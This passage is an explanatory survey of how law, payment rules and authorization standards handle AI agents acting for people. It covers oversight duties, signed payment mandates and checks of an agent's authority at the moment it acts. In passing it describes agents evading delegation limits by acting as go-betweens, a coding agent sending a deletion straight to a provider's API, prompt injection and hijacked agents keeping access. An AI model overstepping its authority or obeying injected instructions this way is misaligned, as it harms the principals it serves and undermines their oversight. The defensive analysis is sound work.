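The common law has a maxim that a delegate may not delegate. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The principal can give that permission without stating it, as when a client hires a large firm and expects its staff to do the work. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is stricter and requires the document to expressly grant the power to delegate.

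The rule protects the principal's choice of delegate. Someone who gives her sister power over her savings has judged her sister's character, not the character of anyone her sister might appoint in her place. Similarly, the engineer may trust the incident agent because she has used it for months, but she has no such experience with the lookup agent, which may run on a different model.

Software often allows further delegation by default, whereas the law does not. Anyone who holds an ordinary macaroon can pass it on, and Token Exchange leaves the decision to the authorization server. Ibrahim and Li describe a limit *K* on the number of further hops, where *K* = 0 forbids an agent to delegate and *K* = 1 allows one more hop. A system that copied the legal default would set *K* to 0 unless the principal chose otherwise.

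Such a limit can't stop an agent from acting as a go-between. With *K* = 0, the payments agent couldn't give the lookup agent any access, but it could carry out the lookup agent's requests under its own token and send back the results. The log would show only the payments agent. A human delegate could evade the rule in the same way, but would risk being held responsible.

The law that restricts delegation also makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The payments agent can't be held responsible, so if the shop wants the same protection, it has to decide which person or company is responsible for each agent that may delegate. Where the agent belongs to someone else, the shop has to settle this by contract.

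### What a complete chain proves

If the shop had recorded every hop correctly, an auditor could quickly establish that the lookup agent, not the engineer, downloaded the year of transactions. The shop could then suspend that agent and leave the others running. South and colleagues add that outsiders would benefit too. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by acts that a third party reasonably believes she authorised. A verifiable delegation would let the third party check whether she had authorised them instead of judging by appearances.

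The engineer approved one agent and asked it one question. She did not choose the lookup agent, set its permissions or know that it existed. People might still hold her responsible, because the record would also lead back to her. Her name comes first because she was the last person to sign in before the work began.

The chain omits both the finance department, which installed the payments agent, and the employer, whose authority the engineer was using. Under a rule that every chain must end at a human being, the chain therefore ends at the employee who typed the request, even when other people made the decisions that allowed the mistake.

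Courts can assign liability without tracing the chain of delegation. South and colleagues discuss a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Without any record of delegation, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

Better tracing reduces privacy. South warns that records detailed enough for an audit also allow companies to follow a person's agents across services and build a profile of her. Cryptographic methods could let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing whom it works for, but fitting them into existing identity standards is still difficult.

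Even a full record of who delegated to whom leaves out the instructions. The payments agent requested one day of data, and the lookup agent fetched a year. The tokens would look the same whether the lookup agent misread a clear request or the payments agent wrote a confusing one. The auditor needs the messages the agents exchanged to find out which happened. If the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only its own part of the exchange.

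## Laws and payment rules that presuppose a deciding person

When an AI agent rejects a job applicant or buys the wrong shoes, a court or a bank may have to determine who is responsible. Some of the rules they would apply require a person to make the decision, or at least to be able to stop it. Since 1999, other rules have allowed software to commit its user to a contract without human review.

### What the EU expects of an overseer

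The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
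- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 mostly calls for a person on the loop, who watches and can step in but need not approve each action. It comes closer to requiring a person in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can relax this rule for police and border control.

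None of this applies yet. Most stand-alone high-risk systems faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

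Many agents will never come under Article 14. Looking for double charges, as the online shop's incident agent does, is not a listed high-risk use, and neither is the kind of coding work PocketOS's agent was doing.

### Five thousand applications a day

Suppose a large employer's agent screens 5,000 job applications a day. At the marketing analyst's pace of 20 seconds each, checking every result would take four full-time reviewers. Article 14 does not require that. The employer could instead give one trained person a daily summary, a sample of rejections, and alerts for unusual results, such as a sudden fall in the share of women on the shortlist. It could also hold all rejection emails until the evening, so that the overseer could reverse a bad batch before any applicant heard about it.

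The stop button would achieve less, because stopping the agent does not undo the decisions it has already made, and it makes about 200 an hour if it works around the clock. People must also be able to oversee the system whenever it is in use, so the employer would need someone on call overnight or would have to switch the agent off.

The Act's explanatory text, in *Recital 73* (law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy), calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. The employer could, for example, make the agent pause after 500 rejections until someone has looked at a sample.

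A fast agent can probably satisfy Article 14 if its effects stay reversible long enough for a person to act. This is much harder for an agent that controls part of an electricity network, since an overseer can stop it but cannot reverse a power cut. The required measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably expect stricter built-in limits on such an agent. It is still unclear how much oversight counts as effective, and no court can enforce the duty against the employer before December 2027.

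### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

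A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "confirm". Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who approves 5,000 rejections with one click would have trouble meeting that standard.

Placing the person at the end of the process may not be enough either. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply when one agent in a chain ranks the applicants and a manager interviews only the top ten.

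Article 22 gives principals little protection. If a woman's own shopping agent spends too much of her money, her complaint is that it exceeded her instructions, and the article does not cover instructions to an agent.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, and choosing checkpoints where a person must approve, such as before an irreversible action. Using checkpoints avoids asking people to approve everything, which the evidence on approval fatigue suggests they do badly. The framework also recommends checking regularly whether the human oversight still works.

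### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that research on how people use algorithmic advice suggests they cannot do what the policies expect. They often miss the algorithm's errors, and they sometimes override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human overseer appears to solve their problems.

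Suppose a welfare agency buys an unreliable tool for detecting fraud. When critics object, the agency can answer that an official makes every final decision. But the official has a few minutes per case and no way to tell which of the tool's scores are wrong. If an innocent family loses its benefits, the official takes the blame for a choice that the agency and the vendor made.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

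One partial reply to Green's objection is that oversight need not replace other safeguards. Article 14 addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. It also requires overseers to understand automation bias, but warning people about a bias does not show that they can overcome it.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) reply instead that a person can oversee a system effectively if she has enough power over it, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Whether oversight fails therefore depends on the circumstances. Their position is close to Green's, since a company would have to show that its overseer meets these conditions. The official in the welfare agency lacks at least access to the relevant facts.

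Besides catching errors, human reviewers can consider facts that the software never had. A rejected applicant can explain a two-year gap in her work history to a reviewer, who can then change the outcome. This is a good reason to offer review on request, which involves far fewer cases than continuous oversight, but a weaker reason to have a supervisor monitor every decision as it happens.

Green wrote about governments, and his remedy depends on institutions that can refuse approval. A private company usually doesn't need such approval to deploy an agent. His criticism of the overseer's role still applies to companies, but someone other than the public, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, would have to demand the evidence.

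### A letter without a decision

The rules above cover when a person should be involved in a decision. An Australian court had to settle whether there can be a decision at all if no person has made up their mind.

Pintarich, a taxpayer, owed tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter from the Australian Taxation Office agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included an estimate of the interest. He paid it, but the office later maintained that he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a template and a computer had generated the letter, but nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

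In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision is made only when someone reaches a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act expresses that conclusion. The letter could be the outward act, but no officer had considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

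Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk without any human mental process, and he thought the law had to take account of this. He also warned against letting officials disown an apparent decision because of what was or was not in their minds when they issued it. On his approach, a court would look at all the circumstances, including how the letter appeared to its recipient.

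If an agency's AI agent carefully weighed a taxpayer's circumstances and wrote to her offering to waive the interest, the agency could argue under the majority's test that it had decided nothing, because there was no human mental process. The test might also harm someone who received an unfavourable letter, because some routes to judicial review in Australia are available only if there is a decision to challenge.

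Parliament can remove the problem by statute. Australia's Migration Act, for instance, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. *Pintarich* matters most where no such statute applies.

The Robodebt scheme, which used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, created pressure for a general solution. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government reform the law on automated decisions. The government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework and opened a consultation in November 2024. Under a separate change to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. This change does not settle whether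 a letter generated by a program binds the agency.

### Approving an exact amount

Payment law requires more of the person than most oversight rules do. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally apply strong customer authentication when someone pays online. The payer must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint).

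Remote payments also require dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. The law states a clear purpose for the person's presence here.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, contrasts such payments with those in which agents decide whether, when and how to pay within preset rules. For example, a woman might tell an agent to buy some running shoes when the price falls below €100. She can authenticate when she gives the instruction, but the final price is not yet known. When the agent finds the shoes for €94, she is asleep and cannot authenticate.

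EU rules contain several ways to take a payment without fresh authentication, but none was designed for this.

| Route | How it works | Difficulty with the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | She adds a shop to a list at her bank, which may then skip authentication | The list does not limit the amount, and the agent may find the shoes elsewhere |
| Recurring payment | She authenticates the first payment in a series | Every payment must have the same amount and payee |
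| Small payment | The bank may skip authentication up to €30, within limits on repeated use | The shoes cost too much |
| Payment started by the merchant | She authenticates an arrangement, and the merchant charges her later | Her own agent starts this purchase, not the merchant |

The last route would let her ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if her authorisation did not state the exact amount and the merchant charged more than she could reasonably have expected. But banks would have to treat her agent's purchase as started by the merchant, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that works for the buyer.

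Her bank could also send the final price to her phone. That would satisfy dynamic linking, but she would either be woken up or miss the sale.

### One pair of shoes, bought two ways

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to use signed limits in place of a person who is present to decide. Google created AP2 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance when releasing version 0.2, which PPC Land dates to 28 April 2026. Google describes the main addition as payments made with no person present, such as buying limited concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

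AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user therefore approves the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls and no language model can alter. Her approval produces two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much she will pay and to whom, and goes to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card.

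The documentation's example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers that costs $199. If the buyer is present, the purchase works like this:

1. She asks for the sneakers. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout listing one pair at $199.
2. The trusted surface shows her the order and the card. She approves, for instance with her fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the same checkout, so nobody can move the payment to another order.
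4. Her wallet verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart and takes the payment. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

If she wants to leave the purchase to the agent, she approves a set of limits instead of an order:

1. The trusted surface shows her the limits. The agent may buy one pair of these sneakers, from one named merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. She approves them, which produces two "open" mandates that name the agent's cryptographic key.
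2. She leaves. The agent finds the sneakers, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.
3. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
4. The wallet checks the signatures, confirms that $199 to this merchant is within her limits, and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks that the item and quantity are within her limits too, and takes the payment.

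The two forms give her different protection when the agent departs from the plan.

| The agent tries to buy | If she is present | If she is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The sneakers for $205 | She sees the price and can refuse | The wallet refuses |
| Different shoes for $150 | She sees the shoes and can refuse | The merchant should refuse |
| A second pair for $199 | She would have to approve again | The rules forbid it, but nobody else has to block it |

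The second row depends on the merchant to refuse a sale that would earn it money. The wallet cannot catch the error because AP2 keeps the contents of the buyer's order out of the payment records to protect her privacy. But if she complains, someone can compare the two mandates and see that the shoes did not match.

The third row shows a larger gap. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. Ordinary code around the language model is supposed to enforce this. AP2 allows wallets, card networks and payment processors to reject a second purchase but does not require them to. If an attacker controls that code as well as the model, the agent might keep buying $199 pairs until the hour is over, and her $200 limit would apply to each purchase separately.

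AP2 does have a budget limit for reusable mandates. To enforce it, someone has to add up the earlier payments, which is the same difficulty the two travel companies had with their shared 100 units. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework that addresses this problem with "Intent Services", a shared record of what the customer authorised and how much of it remains. EMVCo took comments until 30 September 2026, so any binding specification is still some way off.

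Limits also work poorly when a buyer's wishes are hard to describe exactly. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but "close to the main stage" is harder because the protocol's standard limit on items lists identifiers, and the buyer may not know the seat numbers before the sale opens. A merchant that cannot tell whether an order meets her conditions can return an error and have the agent bring her back to approve it, but the tickets may have sold out by then.

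AP2's first form fits dynamic linking well because the buyer sees and approves a $199 payment to a named merchant. In the second form, she approves anything up to $200 in advance. The documentation's glossary calls dynamic linking a core requirement of strong customer authentication, but the protocol does not explain how a purchase made in her absence would meet it.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

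AP2 preserves evidence for resolving disputed charges. A card network could compare the buyer's complaint with the signed mandates and receipts, but the specification leaves the dispute procedure and the decision about who bears the charge to others.

Under existing law, liability for a disputed payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment promptly, and a record that someone used the customer's card does not necessarily prove that the customer consented. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, which means use by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder received no benefit. Both rules work well against thieves but are harder to apply when an agent the customer appointed makes a mistake.

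The next table applies these rules to the sneaker example. Its last column shows what can reasonably be expected, because AP2 contains no liability rule and card networks set their own.

| Her complaint | What the mandates show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief approved the limits on her phone | A valid signature, which may not be hers | Her bank or the merchant |
| The agent paid $250 | A payment above her limit | The company that should have refused it |
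| The merchant sent the wrong size | An order for the right size | The merchant |
| She had pictured a paler gold | An order that matches her limits | She does, unless she can return them |

EU consumers can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so a buyer could send back sneakers that an agent chose badly. The right does not cover tickets for a concert on a fixed date, and the buyer might have no remedy if the agent chose bad seats.

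American Express announced in April that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The cardholder must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions. The cardholder must also first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express has yet to release the full terms.

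In October the company published a framework for recording those instructions. It differs from current systems mainly in that the card issuer learns what the customer authorised before the agent buys anything, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. The issuer can then use the instructions to set limits on the agent's payment credential. No company had yet put the framework into live use when ABC Money reported on it.

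The planned cover may exclude instructions that nobody can verify, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The exclusion is understandable, since an insurer can't check whether a jacket is really nice, but it leaves the cardholder with the errors that are hardest to prevent. If the issuer knows her limit is $200, it can refuse a $250 charge, so she should seldom need to claim for one. She is more likely to need cover when the agent buys a jacket that is within her budget but that she dislikes.

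### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 US model law adopted by every state except New York, takes the opposite approach to *Pintarich*. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the terms.

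Suppose a bakery's program orders flour from a mill when stock runs low, and the mill's program accepts the order overnight. The bakery can't escape the contract by showing that no person was involved at the time. The drafters' official comment explains that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". A person's intention still matters, but she can form it when she sets up the program, long before any particular order.

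The drafters considered unattended software and decided that no person had to be present. This is strong evidence against the claim that law in general depends on a person at the moment of action. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect, as long as the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Section 14 settles only that the absence of human review does not prevent a contract. Several other questions remain:

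- The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer this agreement from how they behaved.
- Other law determines the terms of the contract and whether they are enforceable. A mill could not use section 14 to save an illegal clause.
- The Act does not say how far an agent's authority extends. The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool and expected its user to be responsible for the results, which suits a program that reorders flour better than an agent that misreads a vague request.
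- A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. That rule gives her no similar way out when the mistake is her own agent's.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trades between two programs. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led a trader's software to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader sued. The result depended partly on whether the trader knew that the other side was making a mistake, but no person had known about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer of the trader's software knew when he wrote it and up to the time of the trades. He had not known of any such mistake, and the exchange lost.

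That method worked because the programmer had decided in advance how the software would respond to any market price, which nobody does for a shopping agent. If the agent accepts a price so low that any person would recognise it as an error, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, and neither *Quoine* nor section 14 resolves that question.

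## Checking authority at the moment of action without a person

The shop's gateway let the agent's query through at 3:01 a.m. because it checked only what the engineer had decided at 2 p.m. Most proposed remedies would check an agent's authority at the moment it acts, using facts that are true at that moment. Bucci and colleagues make this their central requirement and note that no widely adopted authorization standard fully specifies it.

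This idea is called execution-time authorization. OAuth services already check a token on every request, but execution-time authorization also checks facts that the grant doesn't contain, such as whether the ticket is still open. Software makes nearly all the decisions, and a person sees only the doubtful ones.

### One query, checked twice

Suppose the shop rebuilds its gateway on this principle. The gateway is the policy enforcement point, and the company's policy service is the policy decision point. When the agent asks for duplicate orders, the query goes through four steps:

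1. The gateway holds the query before it reaches the database.
2. It reads the agent's token, looks up the ticket the token belongs to, and describes the request to the decision point.
3. The decision point compares that description with the company's rules.
4. The gateway runs the query, blocks it, or keeps holding it while a person decides.

The table shows the third step for the same query at two different times.

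| What the decision point checks | Source of the answer | 2:01 p.m. | 3:01 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an active grant cover reading this database? | Authorization server | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ticket open? | Ticket system | Yes | No |
| Does an unbroken chain lead from the engineer to this agent? | The token | Yes | Yes |
| Can the engineer still direct the agent? | Staff rota | Yes | Not until morning |
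| Result | | Allow | Refuse |

The closed ticket is reason enough to refuse the second query. If the ticket were open, the agent could work through the night without the engineer, because under Bucci and colleagues' proposal her earlier instructions still hold while she is away for an expected period.

At 3 p.m. the ticket is open and the grant covers the database, but a complaint about double charges gives the agent no reason to query customers' addresses. The shop could have a rule that refers such queries to the engineer instead.

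The gateway has to get the ticket's status from the ticket system. If it relied on the agent for this, a mistaken or hijacked agent could keep its authority after it should have ended.

### A common format for the question

The decision point and the gateway may come from different vendors, so they need a common format for requests and answers. In January 2026 the OpenID Foundation approved one, usually called AuthZEN after the group that wrote it. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records 81 votes in favour, one against and 25 abstentions. In the format that Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define, the shop's gateway could describe the 3:01 query like this:

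```
{ "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "incident-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "database", "id": "orders" },
  "context":  { "ticket": "4127", "ticket_status": "closed",
                "on_behalf_of": "engineer" } }
```

Every request must include the first three fields. The fourth is optional. AuthZEN has no standard field for the state of a task or the situation of a principal, so the shop invented the names inside the fourth field, and another company's decision point might not recognise them.

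The specification also notes that many decision points keep no records of their own and rely on the gateway to send every relevant fact. If the gateway left out the ticket, the decision point would allow the 3:01 query even though it followed its rules.

AuthZEN permits only two decisions, true and false. To involve a person, the decision point has to refuse the request and attach a note. Each implementation defines what its notes mean. Gazitt and colleagues give the example of a note requiring a stronger sign-in, but that would establish only who the engineer is, not whether she wants the query to run. The shop could program its gateway to contact her when it receives an agreed note, perhaps through CIBA, and then resubmit the request with her approval.

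### Keeping the details attached to a request

Inside the shop, a query may pass from the gateway to a search service and then to the database. If each service forwards the agent's access token, the database can check only that the agent has permission to read. A transaction token carries the details of the specific request. The IETF draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) describes it as a short-lived signed token containing unchangeable information about the user or program, some of the call's parameters, and the circumstances of the call.

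In an early version of the main draft, IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2023), the gateway receives the agent's access token and sends it, with the details of the request, to a transaction token service. That service issues a transaction token, which the gateway and every later service pass along with the query. If the token records that the query concerns 4 May but a faulty search service asks for the whole year, the database can detect the mismatch.

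*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is still a draft, and its current version dates from July 2026. It covers calls within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems, so it doesn't settle what happens when a request moves on to an outside mail provider. The token's details also can't change, so if someone closed the ticket a second after the token was issued, the token would still show it as open, though a short lifetime limits this error.

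### What researchers have built

Zhou and Zhang sort recent systems for controlling agents into four families. Each family works only if certain conditions hold.

| Family | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deriving rules | AgentSpec applies rules when particular events occur | The rules express what the principal wants |
| Identity and delegation | SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests | Services interpret the grant correctly |
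| Checking actions | Progent tests each tool call and its inputs against set conditions | The system's description of each tool is accurate |
| Controlling information | CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool uses it | The labels on the data are right |

The survey compares designs, not performance, and lists the lack of a suitable benchmark among the open problems. Counting the attacks a system stops would not be enough, because an agent with far too much access may complete every test without using the excess. Zhou and Zhang therefore want researchers to measure the unauthorized actions that remain possible as well as those that occur.

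### A cheap server with an administrator's key

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports one of the few detailed tests of an execution-time system, for agents that acquire new resources. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated computer that can only read certain data. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the provider includes an administrator's credential with the computer. Every check on the purchase succeeds, yet the agent now has more power than anyone meant to give it.

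Zhu and Wang's system quarantines whatever the agent acquires, checks with the provider what it can do, and makes a second decision before the agent may use it. The system then issues a single-use permit for each later action. It checks the permit again when the agent uses it, and the check and the action must happen in one indivisible step.

That last condition matters for every system of this kind, because an action can wait in a queue after a check. Shajari describes a trading order that a system approves and queues under version 41 of an agent's authority. Before the order leaves, new evidence about market conditions reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A gateway at the exit rejects the order because it carries the old version number, even though nobody has changed the agent or the written policy. Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker.

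Zhu and Wang wrote 60 main test cases covering five kinds of resource, such as cloud computers, credentials and helper agents. Each kind had eight unsafe cases and four legitimate ones.

| Measure | Result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases stopped | 40 of 40 | An attacker looking for gaps |
| Legitimate cases blocked | 0 of 20 | Ordinary work by real users |
| Median processing time for a complete case | About 2 milliseconds | Storage, networks and outside providers |

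Ten of the 40 unsafe cases passed the earlier stages and failed only at the moment of use, because something changed after the system issued the permit. Checks that ended when the agent received the resource would have missed them. This is direct evidence that a late check catches problems an early one can't, though the researchers designed those ten cases so that the change came after the permit.

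The researchers also tried six simpler checks, such as checking only the price or only the OAuth scope. All six accepted every case, including the 40 unsafe ones. The researchers had built each case to pass those checks, so the result shows that such checks can miss unsafe cases but not how often they would.

The figure of zero refusals in 20 legitimate cases is the least informative. Even if those cases were a random sample of real requests, the result would be compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 14%. PAuth, the system that derives permissions from a user's sentence, gives a better idea of how much such checks can disrupt legitimate work. It had to question the user in 29 of 100 tasks when they kept their original wording.

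In practice, the delay is longer than two milliseconds. If the shop's decision point had to consult three other systems at 20 milliseconds each, every query would take 60 milliseconds longer. An agent that sends one query at a time would take an extra two minutes to get through 2,000 queries, which is tolerable for an investigation but not for high-speed trading.

In a separate test, Zhu and Wang connected parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to software that starts isolated programs on a local machine. Both legitimate runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started a program without authorization. No language model chose the actions in any of these tests.

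The paper also proves eight safety properties, assuming that every relevant action passes through the system and that the information the system receives is authentic. The proof would not have covered PocketOS's agent, which sent its deletion directly to the hosting provider's API, unless the provider enforced the check.

### Someone has to write the rules

A decision point needs rules that software can run. Writing them this way, known as policy as code, lets a team test its rules and review each change as it would for any other program. Bucci and colleagues mention Cedar, Open Policy Agent and XACML as existing tools for the purpose. In simplified form, the shop's policy might be:

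```
allow   if the ticket is open, the table is "orders"
        and the query returns at most 500 rows
ask     if the ticket is open and the table is "customers"
refuse  otherwise
```

Somebody had to choose the 500-row limit, and a ticket about a busy holiday weekend may need 600 rows. A ticket about missing parcels can't be solved without addresses. The engineer would have handled both cases without noticing that they were exceptions.

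Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why adding more rules doesn't solve this. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and some things are too hard to describe or verify. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that nobody mentioned. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out. The paper is about the goals designers give AI systems, but the argument applies equally to access rules. When the shop's policy doesn't cover a situation, the only options are to refuse or ask.

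Shajari adds that putting a requirement into a policy doesn't make it enforceable. The shop could write "do not embarrass a customer", but the gateway can't detect embarrassment.

A correct policy can also lose its meaning on the way to the service that applies it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this accurately. It then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the system has to satisfy a condition that amounts to:

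*effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits*

The symbol means that everything on the left must also appear on the right. Controls that are too strict still meet the condition, but they block useful work. Software can check the condition only if someone keeps an accurate, up-to-date description of what each tool does. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to another company while keeping the same name and accepting the same inputs.

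A language model could judge unforeseen cases against the purpose of the task, but it might misread that purpose, as automated reviewers already have. Even a correct reading would not show that the agent has authority to act. Zhou and Zhang point out that a system called Task Shield tests whether an action contributes to the user's task, which is a test of relevance. Refunding the customers who paid twice would help resolve the shop's ticket, but nobody has authorized the agent to do it.

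The system also needs to record which of the agent's sources may supply facts and which may grant permission, and to keep that record when the agent summarises several sources into one paragraph. For example, if the user has approved Alice as the recipient, the agent may take her address from a company directory. But it may not add Bob because a document contains an instruction to copy him in, however relevant he seems.

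### When a check can't finish

Under default refusal, a system blocks any request it can't confirm. AuthZEN treats an error in an individual evaluation as a refusal, and Bucci and colleagues also recommend default refusal except in emergencies.

Each additional fact the system has to check makes it more likely that an outage will block the agent. If the gateway depends on four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one will be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single service. The failures may also come when the agent is needed most. An overloaded database could bring down the shop's ticket system, and the agent assigned to find the cause would lose access because the gateway can't confirm that its ticket is open.

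Letting requests through during an outage creates a different danger, because an attacker could remove all the checks by disabling the decision point. Refusing requests by default limits the same attacker to stopping the work. A narrow exception may be the best compromise for the shop. When the ticket system is down, the on-call engineer's agent could read orders for 30 minutes, without seeing addresses or changing data, while the gateway alerts her manager.

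Sometimes it is unclear whether an action has already happened. If an agent with permission to buy one printer gets no answer from the seller, the order may or may not have gone through. Letting the agent try again risks buying a second printer, but keeping its permission on hold indefinitely may leave the office without one. Shops and banks usually handle this with an identifier that marks the second attempt as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang note that this method may fail if the agent replans, for instance by ordering a different model from another seller, because the new request no longer resembles the old one.

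### Permitted steps, forbidden result

An agent may be allowed to read customers' addresses and to post on the company's public website. It can then publish the addresses without taking any forbidden step. AuthZEN lets a gateway submit several requests together, but the decision point treats them as independent, so a batch that contains both steps could return "true" twice.

Zhu and Wang's system can enforce a rule that an agent may hold one of these powers but not both. It adds up authority across all current grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party under the same policy version, so an agent can't get around the rule by obtaining a new grant. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep a history of calls and refuse an action that would complete a prohibited sequence. They can only account for calls they observe, and two agents working in parallel need a shared record.

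Listing the prohibited combinations is a large task. Fifty permissions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of them harmless.

Information-flow control avoids the list by attaching a restriction to the data. The shop could label addresses "internal only" and check for the label wherever data leaves the company. But the label has to stay attached when a model summarizes the addresses. A cautious system would label everything the model produces after seeing an address, which might prevent the agent from sending even a harmless report. Several systems in the survey look for another way to finish the task when a label blocks the first one.

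### Four positions on what to build

People who accept that agents create a gap disagree about how to close it. The query at 3:01 a.m. brings out the differences.

| Position | What happens to the query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing standards | The gateway refuses it if the shop has added ticket status to its checks | Each company may define the added facts differently |
| Add a layer that tracks purpose | The gateway refuses it once the task record shows that the task is over | No standard source supplies the task's status |
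| Rely on narrow, transferable permissions | The query runs until the permission expires, but reaches only a few orders | The permission doesn't show that the task is over |
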